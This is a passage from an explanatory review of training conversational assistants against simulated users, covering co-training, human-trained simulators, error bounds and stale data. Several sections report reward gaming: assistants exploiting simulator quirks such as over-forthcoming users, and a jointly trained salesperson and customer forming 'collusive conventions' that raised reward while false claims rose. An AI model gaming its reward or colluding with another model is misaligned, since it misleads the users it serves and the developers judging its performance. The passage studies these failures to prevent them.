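The experiment provides little evidence about exploitation, because every user was the same language model with different amounts of text removed. If that model was too forthcoming, so was every simulated user. The "[inaudible]" marker also showed the assistant that something was missing, whereas a traveller who forgets to mention the locked door at midnight leaves no such sign.

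Mixing base models can also bring little improvement. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to make sales calls about cars. In the test, GPT-5.5 played the customers, and the model succeeded if a customer agreed to further contact in at least one of three calls. It succeeded with 62.8% of customers before reinforcement learning, 84.6% after training with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the customer, and only 64.2% after training with a pool of three frozen models that included DeepSeek V4 Pro.

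Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that training with the other two customers interfered with what the model learned from DeepSeek. The model may also have needed more training, since the pool supplied about 11,900 conversations, whereas Liu, Jiang and colleagues' restaurant assistants had 100,000 for a simpler task.

### Keeping learning simulators honest

Simulators that learn can keep changing as the assistant finds their weaknesses, but they can also co-adapt with it. Joint training was in use before language models were used to simulate users. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes a method in which the assistant and simulator first imitate recorded conversations and then improve together by reinforcement learning.

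Training with many simulated users makes a code shared by the assistant and one simulator less useful, because each simulator meets the assistant only some of the time. It doesn't stop all the simulators from learning the same bad habit. If 100 simulated travellers each get a reward for every requirement the assistant recovers, they will all become over-helpful, just as the single learning traveller did.

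The simulators' reward therefore matters more than their number. Wang, Cai and colleagues rewarded the salesperson for results and the customer for realistic behaviour. When they trained both roles on a shared reward instead, the two developed "collusive conventions" that raised the reward without improving sales.

| How the salesperson trained | Success with the held-out customer | Rate of false claims |
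|---|---|---|
| With a learning customer, separate rewards | 89.6% | 8.5% |
| With a learning customer, shared reward | 38.0% | 23.9% |
| With a frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro customer | 84.6% | 9.9% |

With a shared reward, the salesperson did worse than before reinforcement learning. Separate rewards avoided this, but they depend on a judge that can recognise realistic behaviour. If the judge rates an over-helpful customer as realistic, the customer will learn to be over-helpful. Wang, Yuan and colleagues similarly train their simulator to narrow the sim-to-real gap.

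Slowing the simulator down can also help. In Jacob and colleagues' two-button game, suppose the listener learns at $c$ times the speaker's speed. By the same equations, the pair ends up with the inverted code if

$$\sqrt{c}\,\left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(l - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) < 0$$

where $s$ and $l$ are again the probabilities that the speaker and listener start by following English. With $s = 0.3$ and $l = 0.6$, the pair inverts the code if both learn equally fast but settles on ordinary English if the listener learns less than a quarter as fast. The reverse is also possible. If $s = 0.7$ and $l = 0.4$, a slow listener pulls the speaker into the inverted code. A slow simulator therefore tends to preserve its starting habits, so inspecting it before training is still necessary.

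Wang, Cai and colleagues updated the customer half as often as the salesperson and at a tenth of the salesperson's learning rate. In 30% of cases, they replaced one of the current partners with an earlier checkpoint, so that neither side could adapt entirely to the other's latest behavior. When they removed the checkpoints and the staggered updates, the salesperson's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds and its messages became repetitive templates. Because they removed both at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

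Even with these precautions, some co-adaptation remained. In the negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues used, two agents trained together reached a deal in 97.4% of games with each other, but only 71.3% on average when each played a copy of itself. They reached deals in 92.7% to 98.4% of games with two other language models, so they had learned general skills as well as habits that suited each other. No people took part as customers or negotiators.

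### Can variety replace human data?

Strouse and colleagues' result is the best argument that varied simulated partners can make up for a lack of human data. Their agent trained without any, yet it did better with people than an agent trained with an imitation of human play. An imitation based on limited recordings may be wrong in situations the recordings don't cover, whereas a varied population forces the agent to cope with many kinds of partner. Yu and colleagues' gains with people suggest that variety also helps in conversation.

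But the cooking result may not apply to clarifying questions. In a kitchen, where only a few actions are possible, a half-trained agent that wanders about or blocks the way resembles a human beginner, but a half-trained language model doesn't resemble a traveller who has forgotten a requirement. If every available model volunteers too much information, a large population built from them will too.

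HumanLM's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* trained two simulators with the same algorithm, one on 10,000 replies written by a language model and the other on about 10,000 from real users. Training clearly improved the match with the synthetic replies but made no meaningful difference to the match with the real ones. A method can therefore appear to work on artificial users because they are easier to predict. The results of the 283-person study, which included persona-prompted simulators, also favoured human data.

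The two sides are closer in practice. *Persona Policies* gets its variety from prompts, but it used 495 real customer-service conversations to decide which personas were realistic. *MIMESIS* trains a single simulator to show 13 kinds of behaviour derived from human conversations, such as changing requirements partway through or refusing to clarify. Because both studies relied on human data, neither is evidence that variety works without it.

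Training with varied simulators is best at removing quirks that differ between them, while human data can reveal the quirks they share. The hotel calculation suggests a way to combine the two: the developer can ask each simulator the general question and count how many disclose more than a sample of people did. If well under 47% do, the existing population may be enough. If nearly all do, adding more simulators of the same kind won't help, and the developer has to change how the simulators disclose information.

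That check finds only the quirks someone has thought to look for. A fuller test would train two assistants on the same number of conversations, one with a co-trained population and the other with a simulator fine-tuned on human conversations, and then have the same people use both. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

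## Building the simulated user from human behaviour

A simulator built from records of real conversations can learn when people leave things out, misunderstand a question or give up. Its accuracy is limited by those records, which describe how people behaved with an earlier assistant, not the one in training.

### Learning to write the user's messages

Language models trained on conversations usually learn to predict the assistant's replies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to predict the user's messages instead.

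1. A language model summarises the user's goal in a real conversation, as in Suh and colleagues' training loop.
2. The researchers split the conversation into examples. In the first, UserLM has to produce the opening message from the goal alone. In each later one, it has to produce the user's next message from the goal and the conversation so far. In the last, it has to produce a marker that ends the conversation.
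3. Training adjusts the model so that the real user's words become more probable.

About 344,000 WildChat conversations yielded just over a million examples. The summary in step 1 has to be vague, because a simulator that receives every detail repeats the whole list, like the over-helpful traveller in the hotel example. Naous and colleagues therefore leave the details to the simulator. This suits open-ended requests but is awkward for hotel booking, where the reward depends on four particular requirements that the simulator must be given before it can disclose them.

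The marker in step 2 also matters for clarifying questions. Role-playing simulators rarely end a conversation, and an assistant trained with a user who never leaves loses nothing by asking too many questions.

Naous and colleagues measured how well each model predicts real users by computing its perplexity on conversations that UserLM had not trained on. A perplexity of 7 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words or word fragments.

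| Model, given the user's goal | Perplexity on users' messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained as an assistant | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained as an assistant | 20.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, base model (not trained as an assistant) | 40.9 |
| UserLM-8b, the same base model after fine-tuning on users | 7.4 |

Naous and colleagues report that better assistants make worse simulators. In the table, the larger assistant model predicts users less well than the smaller one. Fine-tuning also worked better from a base model than from an assistant model, probably because assistant training moves a model towards complete, tidy, unambiguous text. But avoiding assistant training isn't enough, since the base model did worst of all until it had learned from real users. There are also exceptions to the rule, such as the tests reported in *MIMESIS*, where Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9 as a simulated user and a general-purpose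 model with 9 billion parameters scored only 50.5.

GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. The drop doesn't prove that UserLM is more realistic, because a simulator that explained the tasks badly would also lower the score. It would be more useful to test whether an assistant trained with a simulator like UserLM serves people better.

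### One assistant, four simulated users

To run that test, Suh and colleagues built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model. They then trained a copy of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, keeping everything else the same.

| Simulator | Opening message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | Invented by the model | Follow a prompt |
| Role-play with a real opening | Copied from a real user | Follow a prompt |
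| Role-play with personas | Copied from a real user | Follow a prompt with a random trait, such as impatience |
| Human-trained | Copied from a real user | Come from a model fine-tuned on about 269,000 WildChat conversations |

The basic prompt already instructed the model to make little effort, start with vague demands, make occasional mistakes and let the assistant ask for clarification. Any lack of realism in this simulator was therefore not due to missing instructions about how users behave.

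The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the help of two anonymous assistants. They first chose a topic that suited them and answered a few questions about it. For at least five turns, they saw two replies side by side, picked the better one and continued from it. Each pair of assistants received at least 450 judgements.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
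|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with human-trained simulator, against trained with basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator brought no measurable gain or harm with people. The interval runs from a loss of three or four points to a gain of nearly five. In the hotel example, by contrast, the trained assistant did far worse with people than before. Participants' comments suggest that gains and losses may have cancelled out, since they liked this assistant's thorough, well-structured drafts but often found them stiff and full of bullet points. Training with the human-trained simulator gave a clear but modest advantage, as the untrained assistant still won about two comparisons in five.

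Suh and colleagues compared the assistants trained with real openings or personas only in automatic tests, not with participants. On WildBench's recorded conversations, assistants trained with basic role-play beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time, compared with 59.9% for real openings, 61.3% for personas and 68.4% for the human-trained simulator. Making the role-play more realistic closed part of the gap between basic role-play and the human-trained simulator. But participants did not notice the gain that basic role-play showed on this benchmark, so the gains from real openings and personas might be smaller with people.

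The human-trained simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points of checklist items, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on a problem with a right answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve it, while success on an open-ended task depends more on finding out what the user wants. By that reasoning, a realistic simulator should improve the assistant's clarifying questions, though the experiment didn't measure them.

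### Exploitation or narrow practice?

The full cross-simulator results help explain why the role-play training failed. The table shows each trained assistant's gain over the untrained one, in points out of 100. The unseen simulator in the last row was trained on later conversations with other models.

| Tested with | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with human-trained simulator |
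|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 20.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Role-play with real openings | 19.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Role-play with personas | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Human-trained simulator | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Unseen human-trained simulator | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained with basic role-play gained 20.0 points with its own simulator, slightly less than the 20.2 gained there by the assistant trained with the human-trained simulator, which had never practised with basic role-play. If the first assistant had been exploiting its partner, it should have beaten all the others with that partner, as the exploiting assistant did in the hotel matrix. Narrow practice seems a better explanation than a quirk that only one assistant had found. The role-playing simulators wrote clear, cooperative follow-ups, so the assistants trained with them got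 little practice with confusing ones.

Suh and colleagues also compared scores by conversation length. When a role-playing simulator was the test user, the gap between the assistant trained with real openings and the one trained on human data stayed about the same as conversations grew longer. When the human-trained simulator was the test user, the gap widened, which fits the same explanation.

The results in the bottom row are encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence, because the two simulators trained on human data came from the same procedure and may share its faults. For example, the fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so Suh and colleagues had the program discard the repeat and generate another message with more randomness.

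### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues then varied the model behind the simulator. The win rates are again on WildBench and against the untrained assistant.

| Simulator | Model | Win rate of the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play with personas | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas | Qwen3, 32 billion | 63.3% |
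| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Human-trained | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 75.0% |

Using a newer and larger role-playing model made no significant difference. Suh and colleagues suspect that such a model writes more fluently but no more like a person. Increasing the size of the human-trained simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not clearly help, but increasing it from 14 to 32 billion did. The assistant trained with the 32-billion simulator won 56.8% of direct comparisons against the one trained with the 14-billion simulator. If the pattern holds, a developer with a limited budget would do better to fine-tune a small simulator on human data than to prompt a large one.

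No participants tested the assistants from the scaling experiment. The user study covered only English writing tasks and an assistant far smaller than those most people use. A stronger assistant might gain less from this training, or might find subtler flaws in the simulator. The confidence intervals reflect variation between conversations but not between training runs, and a second run with the same simulator could produce a somewhat different assistant. Participants judged drafts, so an assistant could win without asking any questions.

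### How much a simulator's errors can matter

These experiments show that a more faithful simulator can help, but not how faithful it has to be. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two returns has an upper limit that depends on the size of the simulator's errors.

A conversation has $H$ exchanges, numbered from 0 to $H-1$, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one exchange. The simulator's error at exchange $i$, written $\delta_i$, compares how likely a person and the simulator are to write each possible next message. It is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, averaged over the conversations that the policy has with real people. For example, if a question has only two possible answers, and people say "no" 50% of the time while the simulator says it 45%, the error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The largest possible error is 2.

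Let $\Delta_t$ be the same kind of sum for the whole conversation up to exchange $t$. The proof then takes four steps.

1. Both kinds of conversation start the same way, so $\Delta_0 = 0$.
2. A new difference can arise only from the user's next message, so $\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \delta_t$. Differences that already exist carry over but don't grow by themselves.
3. The average rewards at exchange $t$ can therefore differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \delta_t)$, which is no more than $R_{\max}(\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_t)$.
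4. Adding up all the exchanges counts the error at exchange 0 $H$ times, the error at exchange 1 $H-1$ times, and so on.

The result is

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i$$

With five exchanges, and an error of 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1 at each, the limit is (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, and the return is at most 5. A policy that scores 4.0 in simulation could therefore score as little as 2.5 with people. With ten exchanges, the limit is 5.5 and the return is at most 10.

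Many of the training set-ups instead give a single reward at the end. Only the last exchange then counts in step 3, and the limit becomes $R_{\max}$ times the plain sum of the errors, or 0.5 out of 1 in the five-exchange case. This limit grows linearly with the conversation's length rather than quadratically, but it is a larger share of the possible return. Both limits are worst cases, and errors that favour the policy in some conversations and hurt it in others partly cancel out.

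$\delta$ can mislead because it averages over the conversations that this particular policy produces. In the hotel example, suppose the untrained assistant asks "Anything else I should know?" 5% of the time, and that every answer either reveals a requirement or doesn't. The simulator is accurate for specific questions, but it always reveals a requirement in response to this general one, while a person does so 30% of the time. Summed over the two outcomes, the error on that question is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

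| Policy | $\delta$ | Limit on the gap over four questions | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 5% general questions | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Trained, 100% general questions | 1.4 | 14 | 2.8 |

The simulator is the same in both rows. A developer who measured it before training would find an error of 0.07 and might consider it nearly perfect, but training moves the assistant to the one question where the simulator is badly wrong. After training, the limit of 14 is useless because the return can't exceed 4.

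### A calibrated simulator without human data

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks, editing a document and tutoring a student in maths. They trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant with a prompted simulator and with a "calibrated" one, which they had fine-tuned on example conversations. The editing score measures overlap with a reference document, from 0 to 100.

| Training | Editing score | Maths accuracy |
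|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator left the assistant's editing score 6.1 points lower than before training. The assistant also wrote about 4,000 tokens per conversation instead of 2,500. Wang and colleagues blame simulated users who accept faulty edits or give away the answer too early. In maths, however, training with the same simulator raised accuracy by seven points. The calibrated simulator raised it further, but the extra gain is within the variation between repeated tests.

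The paper's theory and introduction are about aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but in the example conversations a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The same model played the user in the final tests and marked the maths answers. The calibrated simulator had therefore learned to imitate the user that the assistant would be tested with. The fall in the editing score is a warning about careless simulation, and the experiment supports the general claim that a training simulator should resemble the eventual user, but it provides no evidence about human users.

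### What users think but don't write

A conversation record contains what the user wrote but not why. Someone who asks for "something else" may have found the first answer wrong, too long or dull. *MIMESIS* therefore trained its simulator first on ordinary conversations, then on a dataset in which users had reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to each reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message.

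The team then used reinforcement learning to teach the simulated user the 13 behaviours, which include keeping a criterion hidden, gradually changing the goal and declining to answer a clarifying question. The reward penalised messages that described the behaviour instead of showing it, which helps prevent the overacting that instructions tend to produce.

The resulting simulator resembles people more closely than prompted models do. On a measure of how users exchange information in conversation, it scored 91.3 out of 100 for agreement with real users, compared with 69.5 for Claude Opus 5. A GPT-5.5 assistant's success rate with purpose-built simulators, including this one, was within about 10 points of its rate with human users, while the gap was at least 14.9 points with every off-the-shelf model.

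As a training partner, it beat GPT-5.5 by 1.5 to 4.6 points across the nine unseen test simulators. A coaching method added another 1.6 points on average. After each conversation, a language model reads the simulated user's thoughts and reactions and writes a short note on how the assistant could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the assistant's replies that the note makes more probable. But all nine test users were language models, and the comparison includes no untrained assistant, so it is unclear how much either kind of training helped. Coaching also makes the assistant more dependent on the simulator, because the simulator invents the user's private thoughts.

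*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulator rate the assistant at every turn. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro read WildChat conversations and infer what each user thought of each reply, then fine-tuned simulators to produce both the judgement and the next message. They checked the simulators' ratings against 909 conversations that people had rated. The 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves plenty of room for an assistant to get high ratings from the simulator without satisfying the user.

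The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with five combinations of simulator and reward, and measured the share of WildBench checklist items it satisfied.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Outside judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Human-trained, messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% |
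| Human-trained, messages and judgements | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Human-trained, messages and judgements | Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

Dropping the outside judge cut computation by more than half, which is the clearest benefit. The differences in quality are small. With an outside judge, replacing the role-playing simulator with one trained on users' messages gained only 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated tests. The gain in Suh and colleagues' study was 4.9 points. Simulator size may explain part of the difference, because the simulators here had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion and human-trained simulators seem to improve with size. Still, the benefit of human data on this benchmark evidently depends on the set-up, and no people used these assistants.

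### A building assistant tested with people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a non-conversational assistant with a model of human behaviour and then tested it with people. The assistant helps a player build a particular house in the building game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. Both receive the same reward, which rises with each correct block and falls with each wrong one. The assistant has to infer the goal from the player's actions, as a booking assistant has to infer requirements from a traveller's words.

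During training, a program took the place of the human player. The versions of this program that produced the most helpful assistants combined imitation of recorded players with planning ahead. The assistant learned to predict what the player would do next and which blocks would earn reward, and used these predictions to choose its own actions. The simulated player completed 71% of the house in about 200 actions when it worked alone, and 80% in 158 actions with the trained assistant.

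The assistant helped real people too. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with it than without it and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human helper. It also responded sensibly to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other blocks at that height.

This shows that an imperfect model of people can be good enough to train a useful assistant. But this is easier in Minecraft than in conversation. The player can only move, place a block or break one, and the reward comes from comparing the building with the plan, so there is no judge to mislead. Breaking a block is also easier to interpret than a remark like "I don't mind". Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models but have not done so in this work.

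### How human data goes stale

Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may move beyond its simulator's training data, and this risk remains when the data comes from people. Their main simulator was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, so it has to extrapolate how people would respond to anything those models never wrote.

The problem may be especially bad for clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training on ratings of single replies discourages assistants from asking them. If the older models rarely asked, the records contain few human answers to such questions. A simulator will then have little evidence of how people answer them, which is the evidence most needed for training an assistant that asks questions.

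Labels can also carry the old assistant's behaviour into the simulator. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) examine the common practice of labelling each recorded user based on the whole conversation, for example as "easily frustrated". A user may have become frustrated only because the old assistant was unhelpful, but a simulator given this label will act frustrated even with a perfect assistant.

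In their numerical example, an assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the better product 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations carry the label "made a purchase". A new assistant always recommends the better product, so its true success rate is 80%. But a simulator that first draws a label from the old records and then acts it out still buys only 50% of the time. If simulated purchases were the training reward, training would not teach the assistant which product is better.

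The goal summaries in UserLM and in Suh and colleagues' study may have a mild form of this problem, because a language model writes them after reading the whole conversation. A goal could include something the user wanted only after the old assistant had suggested it. Keeping the summary general reduces this risk.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose labelling only what was true of the user before the conversation, or having the simulator update the user's mood and intentions each turn from what has happened so far. They also tried giving the simulator the assistant's instructions. They trained simulators on conversations between people and nine shopping assistants, then tested them with four other assistants. With an extremely terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per message, the simulator with whole-conversation labels wrote 25.4, and the simulator with turn-by-turn states and the assistant's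 instructions wrote 11.8.

Those assistants differed in their written instructions, which the simulator could read. Reinforcement learning changes an assistant's behaviour while its instructions stay the same, so a developer would have to describe the new behaviour to the simulator, for instance in a short summary updated during training. Without such a description, the turn-by-turn simulator wrote 14.1 words per message, still much closer to the human figure than 25.4 is.

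### Testing the simulator with an unfamiliar assistant

A developer can check in advance how a simulator responds to a change in the assistant. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected over 4,000 conversations about clothes shopping. Shoppers talked to either a good assistant or a deliberately bad one that misread their requests and searched poorly, without knowing which they had. They reported their satisfaction and frustration at each turn.

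The researchers then trained a simulator only on conversations with the good assistant and had it talk to the bad one, a test they call counterfactual validation. Real shoppers had used the bad assistant too, so the researchers knew how people had reacted to it. Meshi and Goldman (2026) write in Google's article on *ConvApparel* that a prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, while a fine-tuned one became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had. A simulator given similar human conversations as examples in its prompt also adapted. But a program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones.

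A simulator used for training should pass this test, but passing is not enough. The test measures whether the simulated shopper notices an obviously bad assistant. An assistant that exploits the simulator also behaves in unfamiliar ways, but its odd behaviour makes the simulated user more forthcoming or more satisfied. A developer could adapt the method by recording people with an assistant that asks only vague questions, then checking whether a simulator with no exposure to such an assistant becomes as unhelpful as they do. Nobody has yet trained an assistant with ConvApparel simulators and measured the result with people, which Meshi and Goldman name as the next step.

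### Looking for the worst error

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a simulator accurate on average over the recorded conversations. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong aim, since a simulator can be right 99% of the time and still fail at one step that a policy learns to repeat. They propose to choose the simulator whose largest gap, over all the policies under consideration, is as small as possible:

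$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\; \max_{\pi}\; |J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|$$

This is a game in which one player looks for the policy that exposes the simulator's biggest error and the other corrects the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can do this search, using an estimate of the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The policy it finds shows where to collect more real data. In their continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance.

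In the hotel example, such a search should soon find the question "Anything else I should know?", even if the untrained assistant hardly ever asks it. The developer would then put that question to some travellers and use their answers to correct the simulator before training the real assistant. Each new question needs human answers because only people can show how wrong a simulated reply is, whereas a robot or a physics program can supply thousands of real measurements overnight. The search would also need limits so that it doesn't waste those answers on gibberish that no sensible assistant would write. Dann and colleagues did not test the method on conversation.

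### Short simulations and fresh data

An easier precaution is to simulate less. Suh and colleagues suggest starting partway through a real conversation and simulating only the user's next turn or two. Under the limit derived above, the gap for two exchanges with an error of 0.1 each can be as large as 0.3 out of 2, or 15% of the possible return, compared with 30% for five exchanges.

Short simulations discourage clarifying questions in particular. A question takes up a turn now and helps only later, so if the simulation stops before then, the assistant learns to answer at once. The real opening also contains the old assistant's replies, so the new one never has to recover from its own early mistakes. Training entirely on recorded contexts is the extreme case, and in Wang and colleagues' maths task it raised accuracy to 85.0%, less than either simulator did. Suh and colleagues recommend studying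 how long the simulated part should be, and possibly varying it during training.

The most direct remedy for stale data is to let people use the partly trained assistant, add their conversations to the records, retrain the simulator and continue training. The new conversations concentrate on whatever the assistant has started to do. If the general question used to make up 5% of the assistant's questions, 1,000 recorded questions provide about 50 human answers to it. If training has raised the share to 74%, the next 1,000 provide about 740, most of them unhelpful, and the retrained simulator will stop rewarding the question.

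Retraining on human messages also avoids the main danger of co-training, because the simulator learns to match what people wrote and gets no reward when the assistant succeeds. But one round may not be enough. Once the general question stops working, the assistant may find another weakness in the simulator, and each correction requires more people to talk to an assistant that has just learned a bad habit. Suh and colleagues therefore propose collecting human messages occasionally, between long stretches of simulation. They have not tried this, so it isn't known how often the simulator would need new data or how many conversations each round would take.
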